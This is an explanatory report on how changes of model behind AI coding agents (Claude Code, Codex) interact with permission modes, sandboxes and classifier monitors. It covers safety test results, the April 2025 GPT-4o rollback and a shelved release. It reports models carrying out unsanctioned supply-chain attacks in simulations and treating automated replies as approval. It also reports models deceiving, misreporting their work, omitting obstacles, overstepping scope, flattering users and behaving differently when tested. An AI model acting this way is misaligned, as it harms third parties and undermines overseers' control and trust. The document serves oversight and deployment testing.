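The second model in auto mode is a classifier, which reviews each remaining action before it runs. By default it blocks deploying software to live systems, mass deletion in cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside addresses, among many other things. It sees the user's messages and most of the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code leaves the contents of files and web pages out of the requests it sends to the classifier, so that hostile text in them cannot influence the verdict directly. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace human review of sensitive operations.

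Users can add their own rules to any mode. A deny rule blocks a specified kind of action in every mode, even bypassPermissions. A user can also state a limit in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to push code to a shared repository. The classifier treats this as a reason to block the action, but the limit can be lost if the program shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

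A sandbox, unlike a permission mode, limits which files and network addresses a running command can reach. An agent in a tight sandbox can do little damage outside it, even if the mode allows a bad command.

### What stays fixed when an alias moves

If a programmer using Claude Code referred to the model by an alias, and the provider pointed that alias to a newer model, the effects would be as follows.

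| Part of the agent | After the alias moves |
|---|---|
| Product name and alias | Same |
| Permission mode the user has set | Same, if it works with the new model |
| Allow and deny rules | Same |
| Sandbox settings | Same |
| Classifier in auto mode | Usually the same |
| Actions the model attempts | May differ |

The classifier that reviews actions is normally Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the session uses. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code generally uses the session's own model instead, so changing that model would also change the classifier. If the new model fails to recognize that an action is harmful, it might both propose and approve it.

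The permission mode can also change if the user has never set one. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, interactive sessions start in auto mode by default only if the model supports it, which Opus 4.7 does but Opus 4.6 does not. If a model alias moves from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, a programmer using Bedrock could go from approving each command to having a classifier approve most of them.

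Updates to the program have also changed the starting mode. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, users had to switch it on, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode by default, whereas in earlier versions they started in Manual. Claude Code shows a notice the first time this default applies, and users who have chosen another mode in their personal settings normally keep that mode.

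A mode's rules can also change while its name stays the same. Claude Code's auto mode began blocking attempts to obtain certain cloud credentials in version 2.1.257, and some links that carry data to public sharing sites in version 2.1.261. These changes made auto mode stricter, but a user who sees only "auto mode on" cannot tell which rules apply.

### The replacement of GPT-5.5 in Codex

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would remove GPT-5.5 from its coding agent, Codex, on 14 October for people who sign in through a ChatGPT plan. Developers who pay for direct access through OpenAI's programming interface (API) could keep using the model, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*. Two colleagues using Codex can therefore run different models, depending on how they signed in.

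OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol to replace GPT-5.5, according to *Новую GPT-5.5 уже отправляют на пенсию. Модель исчезнет из ChatGPT 14 октября* (2026). It told customers to update shared workspace settings, custom agents, scheduled tasks and any scripts that name the old model. Scheduled tasks can run with nobody watching. A nightly task that has tidied a code repository for months using GPT-5.5 could run on a different model the next night, with the same instructions and permissions.

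This was the second such change in about six weeks. On 31 August, OpenAI (2026) had removed GPT-5.4 from Codex for the same group of users and named GPT-5.6 Terra as its replacement. Some customers do not need to do anything when a model is removed. *The Codex Model Sunset* (2026), by Vaughan, a developer who writes about Codex, explained that an earlier round had already moved people who use whatever model the menu offers. They may never have decided to change models.

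Codex keeps the model separate from the approval and sandbox settings. *The GPT-5.6 Migration Playbook* (Vaughan, 2026) shows that a user can move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Terra by editing the line that names the model and setting how much reasoning it should do. The other settings stay the same, so permissions someone chose for one model carry over to another without a fresh decision.

Codex also has named profiles, which bundle the model with sandbox and approval settings. A team could create a profile that pairs a new model with stricter approval settings, then relax those settings after a few weeks. Moving to GPT-5.6 may also require a newer version of the Codex program, so the model and the program can change at the same time. If the agent then behaves differently, the team will not know which change caused it.

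### GPT-4's changing answers in 2023

Researchers have measured differences between model versions since before coding agents were common. In June 2023 OpenAI moved the alias "gpt-4" from a version released in March to a new one. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) gave both versions the same tasks in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether particular numbers were prime fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

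Many readers took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that the study had confused behaviour with ability. Every number in the first version of the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score close to 100 per cent, and one that always answered "not prime" would score close to zero. A change in the model's usual answer would therefore look like a loss of mathematical ability.

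When Chen and colleagues later added an equal number of composite (non-prime) numbers, the fall was smaller, from 84 to 51 per cent. The June version's score is about what a model would get by answering "not prime" almost every time. But the March version scored too high to have been giving the same answer every time, so the criticism does not explain the whole decline.

Formatting explains the programming result. The June version tended to put marks around its code that display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running unless someone removes them. The test checked whether the code ran as delivered, not whether the program was correct without the marks, so it could not show that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

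Narayanan and Kapoor were right about ability, but a change in behaviour can be just as disruptive. Software that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have broken when the model began putting formatting marks around its code, even if the code itself was good. Similarly, a permission mode that suited the behaviour of an agent's old model may not suit that of the new one, even if the new model is better at every task.

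### AISI's simulated attacks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has measured a difference in behaviour with more serious consequences. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested how often the model would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. The tests followed incidents in which AI systems had done this to real organisations during security evaluations. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other AI models simulated everything the tested model did, so no real system was involved.

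AISI asked each model only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, then counted the runs in which the model carried out a full supply-chain attack on simulated projects outside the task. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried one out in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 never did, although AISI gave it a smaller set of tests (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

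These rates do not describe ordinary use. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI designed to block such activity, to see what the models would attempt without them. It also chose situations similar to those that had caused trouble before, whereas most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anything. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would on real systems.

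Comparing models is more informative than any single rate, but it has the same limitation, because one model may recognise a simulation more often than another. The comparison is also relevant to the change in Codex, because customers who moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol went from a model with no such attacks in AISI's tests to one with some. AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

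#### Asking for permission

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, whereas the two older models never asked, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The automated reply was to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

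Astra's rate may overstate the danger in supervised use, where a person might have prevented some of these attacks by refusing. It is a better guide to unattended work, where a question may get an automatic answer or none. The next model may choose to ask less often, but in Manual mode the Claude Code program will still stop to ask before most commands that could change something.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an approval must name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, so an instruction to "use your best judgement" should not unblock an action.

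AISI also reran the ten scenarios most likely to provoke the behaviour, this time telling Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or from 52 to about 8 per cent. Users can therefore reduce the risk considerably by stating the limits of a task, but written instructions did not stop every attack and, unlike a sandbox or deny rule, they depend on the model choosing to follow them.

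#### OpenAI's opposite result

OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests, reporting in its safety overview that Astra tends to break security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one comparison, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

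Both results can be correct, because the two organisations tested different situations. Astra may respect limits that Sol ignored in OpenAI's tests and still attack more often than Sol in AISI's tests. The compatibility score for updates reflects a similar distinction, since a new version can be right more often overall and still fail where the old one succeeded. Saying only that one model is safer than another would hide these differences.

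OpenAI's result does not justify giving Astra wider permissions everywhere. On 9 September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how some of its evaluations related to the model's training, and to add that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI's result does not show that Astra is worse at staying within its limits in everyday programming.

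#### A difference in ability

The same models also differ in how well they can carry out an attack when asked. In December 2026 AISI reported a test on a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had no human defenders. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

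This test measured ability, while the supply-chain tests also measured what models attempt without being asked. Both matter for permissions, because a weak model that tries to leave its sandbox will probably fail, but a stronger one might succeed with the same settings. A loose sandbox that a programmer found adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol may not contain GPT-6 Astra.

### Changes under the same model name

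An agent can also behave differently when its provider has not announced a new model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. About 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third interfered with how the system selected the next piece of text.

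Anthropic had not retrained the models, and customers were still using them under the same names. Anthropic's routine evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also affected different users at different times, so their complaints looked inconsistent.

Changes to the program around the model caused a later set of problems. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), Anthropic traced complaints to three changes it had made in March and April. One lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. Another had a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. The third, an instruction to write more briefly, made its programming worse. Anthropic reversed or corrected all three.

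Choosing a fixed version would not have protected users from these faults, because it fixes the trained model but not the servers that run it or the program around it. Providers also sometimes deliberately change a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The main complaint in both of Anthropic's reports was poor work, not forbidden actions. But an agent that no longer has its reasoning for an earlier change might undo that change, and acceptEdits mode would let it do so without the user's approval.

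### Out-of-scope actions over 200 tasks

A small change in a model's behaviour can matter a great deal to someone who uses an agent every day. Suppose the old model takes an action outside the scope of the request in 0.1 per cent of tasks and the new model in 0.4 per cent. These rates are invented, and far below those in AISI's simulations. If the tasks are independent and each has the same probability *p* of such an action, the chance of at least one in *n* tasks is:

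1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Over 200 tasks, the chance of at least one such action is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent, with the old model and 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent, with the new one. The user has gone from probably seeing none to probably seeing at least one under the same permission mode.

These figures assume that every out-of-scope action gets through. A stricter mode would stop some of them, as the next table shows.

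| Share of out-of-scope actions stopped | Old model | New model |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 18% | 55% |
| Half | 10% | 33% |
| 90 per cent | 2% | 8% |

To bring the new model back to the old model's 18 per cent, the mode would have to stop three in four out-of-scope actions. A user could achieve this by switching from a permissive mode to a stricter one, but only after learning that the new model needed it. A permission prompt also doesn't stop an action if the user approves it out of habit, which months of harmless requests from the old model encourage.

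Real tasks are often not independent. Suppose the 200 tasks are 20 scheduled jobs that each run ten times, and each job either always leads to an out-of-scope action or never does. With the new model, the chance of having at least one such job is only about 8 per cent, but a user who has one would get ten unwanted actions instead of one. Clustering makes unwanted actions less likely to occur at all but more numerous if they do, which is a good reason to watch the first run of every scheduled job after a change of model.

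Users would rarely notice the difference between the two models from experience alone. Even with the new model, a user has a 45 per cent chance of completing 200 tasks without an out-of-scope action, and might reasonably conclude that nothing has changed. An analyst would need more than 4,000 tasks with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing the difference in rates from chance. A large company might collect that many within weeks, but one programmer could take years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model again by then.

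Blocked actions offer a quicker signal because they should be more common than harmful ones that get through. In auto mode, Claude Code lists recent blocks, and after three in a row or 20 in a session, it pauses the mode and returns to asking the user. If these pauses become more frequent after the model changes, the new model may be attempting more than the old one did. But the classifier or its rules may also have changed, so a team comparing two models needs to record the versions of both the program and the classifier.

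## Whether an agent's model should update automatically

Users can rarely tell from experience that a new model has made an agent riskier, so it matters who decides when the model changes. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic encourage customers to move to current models, and they eventually retire the old ones. A company that runs an agent for its own work or for its customers (a deployer) may prefer to keep a fixed version until the new one passes the company's tests.

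### Why providers want everyone on current models

Old models are expensive to keep because each one needs computing hardware, however few customers still use it. Anthropic retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases", according to its *Model deprecations*. When OpenAI announced the end of a group of older models in April 2026, it wrote in *Deprecations* that it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model.

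Security is a better argument for updating. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against those it had found in earlier rounds. An attacker who finds a jailbreak for one version can use it for as long as the deployer keeps that version, unless the provider blocks it with a filter outside the model.

Newer models can also do more for less money. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, produce better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens (the units of text that customers pay for), according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

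But a newer model isn't better in every respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI also found that the models were less resistant to jailbreaks in some respects, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. The security argument therefore supports fixing known weaknesses quickly, but it doesn't show that every new model is safer for every deployer.

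### Why a deployer might wait

Instructions written for one model may not suit the next. GPT-6.2 Astra writes more briefly by default than earlier models, so OpenAI advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. An instruction that usefully shortened GPT-6 Astra's answers could make GPT-6.2 Astra's too short.

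Even a change that makes an agent more cautious can cause trouble. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. A programmer working with it can answer at once, but a scheduled job might sit idle all night. OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but to check before doing anything destructive. A deployer needs time to find out which of its jobs need that instruction.

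A fixed version gives the deployer that time, and both providers recommend using it for tests. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before switching live work. Anthropic recommends thorough testing well before the old model's retirement date. But customers have to do this testing themselves. OpenAI scheduled its own testing tool, Evals, to close on 30 November 2026 and directed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

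People also want to keep old models for reasons unrelated to testing. VentureBeat reported on users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. One critic argued that the campaign was evidence of a problem, because the model was unusually prone to flattering people and reinforcing delusions. Preferring the familiar version is therefore a weaker reason to delay an update than a failed test.

### How long a fixed version lasts

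Neither provider promises to keep a fixed version indefinitely. The table gives the minimum notice each one promises before retiring a model, with a recent example of each kind.

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Example, from notice to retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants, including Codex models | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: 1 October 2026 to 1 April 2027 |
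| OpenAI, previews | Can be as short as 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-cyber-preview: 5 November 2026 to 1 February 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 |

OpenAI may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It also gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, although that model does not obviously belong to either category with a shorter notice period.

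Anthropic publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. A model may remain available after that date. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still available in early December 2026, though Anthropic had promised to keep it only until 15 October. Recent Claude models have lasted a little over a year. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly 12 months after the date in its version name, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months. A deployer that adopts a model six months after its release may therefore have to start replacing it within a year.

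Suppose a deployer needs two weeks to run its tests and three weeks to correct its prompts after a failure. Sixty days' notice allows one round of corrections and a second test, but if that test fails too, the old model will be retired before the deployer can try again. Six months would allow four rounds. A careful deployer can start before the notice arrives if the replacement is already available, as Opus 5.5, the recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, was when Anthropic sent its notice. If the replacement still fails when the old model is retired, the deployer has to use it anyway, find another model or switch the agent off.

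Using an alias doesn't necessarily avoid a model's shutdown deadline. OpenAI set the same shutdown date for the alias "gpt-5" as for the fixed version dated 7 August 2025. In some cases a developer may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity. A large bank might be able to get more time for its tests this way, but a small company probably couldn't afford it.

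Customers who reach a model through another company may have less time before it is removed. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* scheduled Claude Opus 4's removal from the data platform for 1 May, more than six weeks before Anthropic's own date and 17 days after Anthropic's announcement. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, normally emails customers 14 days before it removes a model, though it may adjust this to match the schedule of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

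Providers also differ in how they handle a model's retirement. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it return an error. The automation service Make warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that their workflows would fail until they chose another model. Microsoft's Azure began upgrading standard GPT-4o deployments automatically on 9 March 2026, about three weeks before they were due to retire, according to the tracking site *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*. An error stops the work, but it also prevents an agent from continuing with a model that nobody at the company has tested. Stopping is usually safer for an agent that can delete files or send data outside the company, but if an agent answers customers' questions about opening hours, an automatic upgrade may be better than no answer.

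### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The name stayed the same, but the model became sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers and OpenAI adjusts it towards those that score better on a mixture of signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together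 they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's review before release had several parts, and none of them stopped the update:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but no release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

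OpenAI weighed good measurements against its testers' vaguer doubts and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was especially misleading because people tend to like being agreed with, so the trial rewarded the update's sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models had a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI had not tested the update against that standard before release.

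By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates, explain their known limitations and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. It has since published tests for at least one update that kept the models' old names. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for that October 2026 update, includes tests of whether the models obey restrictions and avoid deceiving users.

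### How the withdrawal differed from a recall

The withdrawal resembles Tesla's removal of the rolling stop, since both companies added a behaviour in one update and removed it in another, but different duties applied to each withdrawal.

A carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA. OpenAI reported the GPT-4o fault to the public on its own website, and did not mention a report to a regulator in either of its two accounts. The developer Willison (2025) criticised the first account as "relatively thin" and welcomed the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. The second account is in one way more open than Tesla's recall filings, because OpenAI described its testers' doubts and its decision to override them. But OpenAI chose what to include, and it did not publish figures on how many conversations the fault affected or whether anyone was harmed.

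A recall also requires the maker to notify owners, but OpenAI's accounts mention no message to people who had used the faulty version. Someone who left a job on 26 April after ChatGPT praised the idea would have learned that the advice was suspect only by coming across the news. Restoring the old model corrected later conversations but didn't undo decisions people had already made.

OpenAI itself decided that the fix worked, while NHTSA can open a recall query if it doubts a carmaker's remedy. This difference mattered less here than it would have with new software, because OpenAI restored a version people had already been using. The fix also reached everyone within about a day after the rollback began, because the model runs on servers that OpenAI controls. By contrast, nearly 24,000 cars still lacked the Autosteer remedy after two years.

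### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October and put in ChatGPT and Codex. Internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, and in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

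The same model was better at finishing complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. A more persistent agent may be more likely to work around an obstacle that exists for a good reason. In some cases, GPT-6.1 Astra turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within scope.

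If OpenAI had released the model, Codex users could have received an agent that did more while checking with them less often, without changing any of their settings. A strict mode would still have stopped it at many risky steps. In a permissive mode, users would have depended on the model's reports on its own work, which were less reliable than before.

The decision suggests that OpenAI had learned from the GPT-4o update. This time it did not let good results on one measure outweigh bad behaviour on another, even though that meant abandoning a planned launch. But OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and judged the result itself. It did not need an outside authority's agreement, whereas Tesla needs RDW's before it changes FSD in the Netherlands. A company under more commercial pressure could have released the model despite the same results.

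OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The new model's tendency to omit known obstacles resembles the poor reporting that contributed to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI's summary compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much the company improved on GPT-6.1 Astra.

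### Cars and agents compared

| Question | Car with a Level 2 feature | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the level or mode? | The maker declares the level | The user or the deployer chooses the mode, or accepts the provider's default |
| Who approves a change? | In the US, the maker. Under type approval, an authority decides on changes that affect the approval | The provider decides what to release. A deployer with a fixed version decides when to switch, until that version retires |
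| Can the user refuse? | A Tesla owner can postpone an update but cannot reverse it | With a fixed version, yes, until it retires. Users of a default model or an alias may have no choice |
| What enforces the limits? | The car can warn an inattentive driver or suspend the feature, but the driver must catch its mistakes | The program can block an action, and a sandbox can keep it away from files and networks |

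The comparison fails most clearly in the last row, because a permission mode can block an action, while the Level 2 label only gives the driver a duty to supervise. An agent can also wait at a permission prompt for an hour without harm, but a car approaching a junction can't pause while its driver decides what to do.

This advantage applies only to actions the mode blocks. For actions it permits, such as editing project files, the user has to catch mistakes, much as the driver of a Level 2 car does, except that many bad edits can be undone.

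A deployer can also test an update far more safely than a car owner, who has to drive through a difficult junction to find out how new software handles it. The deployer can give the old and new models the same task in separate copies of a project and compare the results before either model works on the real project.

### Rerunning tests after a model change

Both providers already recommend testing a replacement model, so the proposal to rerun tests at every model change mainly makes their advice a rule. The deployer would keep a set of past tasks, run them on the new model, and switch the agent to it only if the results were good enough.

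Running the tests is usually cheaper than having someone review the results. In a hypothetical case, a deployer has 300 recorded tasks and each run costs 50 cents, so testing the old and new models costs $300. If the models behave differently in 60 tasks and a programmer needs five minutes to judge each difference, the review takes five hours. Review time grows with every model change and every new kind of job. A small company might reasonably test only the jobs that could do serious damage.

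Tests also miss whatever nobody thought to include, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A deployer whose old agent never tried to evade a restriction probably has no test for evasion. It therefore needs tasks in which exceeding instructions would help the agent, such as one it could finish faster by using a password without permission.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often adjust their behaviour to what they think a test is measuring. The models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what OpenAI expected. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. A deployer can therefore put more trust in a test comparison between two models than in the exact failure rate measured for either one.

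### Resetting permissions after a model change

Under a stricter rule, the agent's program would withdraw earlier approvals whenever the underlying model changes. The user gave those approvals based on how the old model behaved, so they would be restored only if the user approved again after seeing how the new model behaves.

A team can already do much of this by hand with a stricter Codex profile for the new model. OpenAI's API also does a related reset automatically, but it affects the model's saved reasoning, not its permissions. Search Engine Journal reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, the API discards reasoning from earlier in a conversation when the customer switches to an older model, and in some other cases. Software can therefore detect at least some model changes and respond without waiting for the user.

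If a full reset made 20 programmers each approve 30 kinds of command again, at ten seconds each, the team would lose less than two hours in total. The greater problem is that someone facing 30 familiar questions in a morning will probably approve them all without reading, and may then do the same with a request that needs scrutiny. Scheduled jobs would also stop at the first prompt if nobody was there to answer.

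A short period of supervision is likely to reveal only common problems. If the new model exceeds its instructions in one task in ten, a user who watches 30 tasks has about a 96 per cent chance of seeing it happen. At the 0.4 per cent rate from the earlier example, the chance is about 11 per cent. After 30 clean tasks, the user can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 10 per cent, but that limit is too high for an agent that can delete a customer database.

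A partial reset would avoid most of the unnecessary prompts. The program could keep permission to read project files, along with every deny rule and sandbox limit, since these are just as useful with a new model. It would withdraw approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, deploying software to live systems or sending files outside the company. For scheduled jobs, the deployer could first run the new model in a copy of the project and keep the old version on the real one until a person has checked the results. The old version would have to remain available during this period, so a deployer on Anthropic's 60-day notice would have to start testing early. If a serious security flaw makes the old version unsafe to keep, the deployer could switch models at once and run the new one in the strictest mode until the tests are done.
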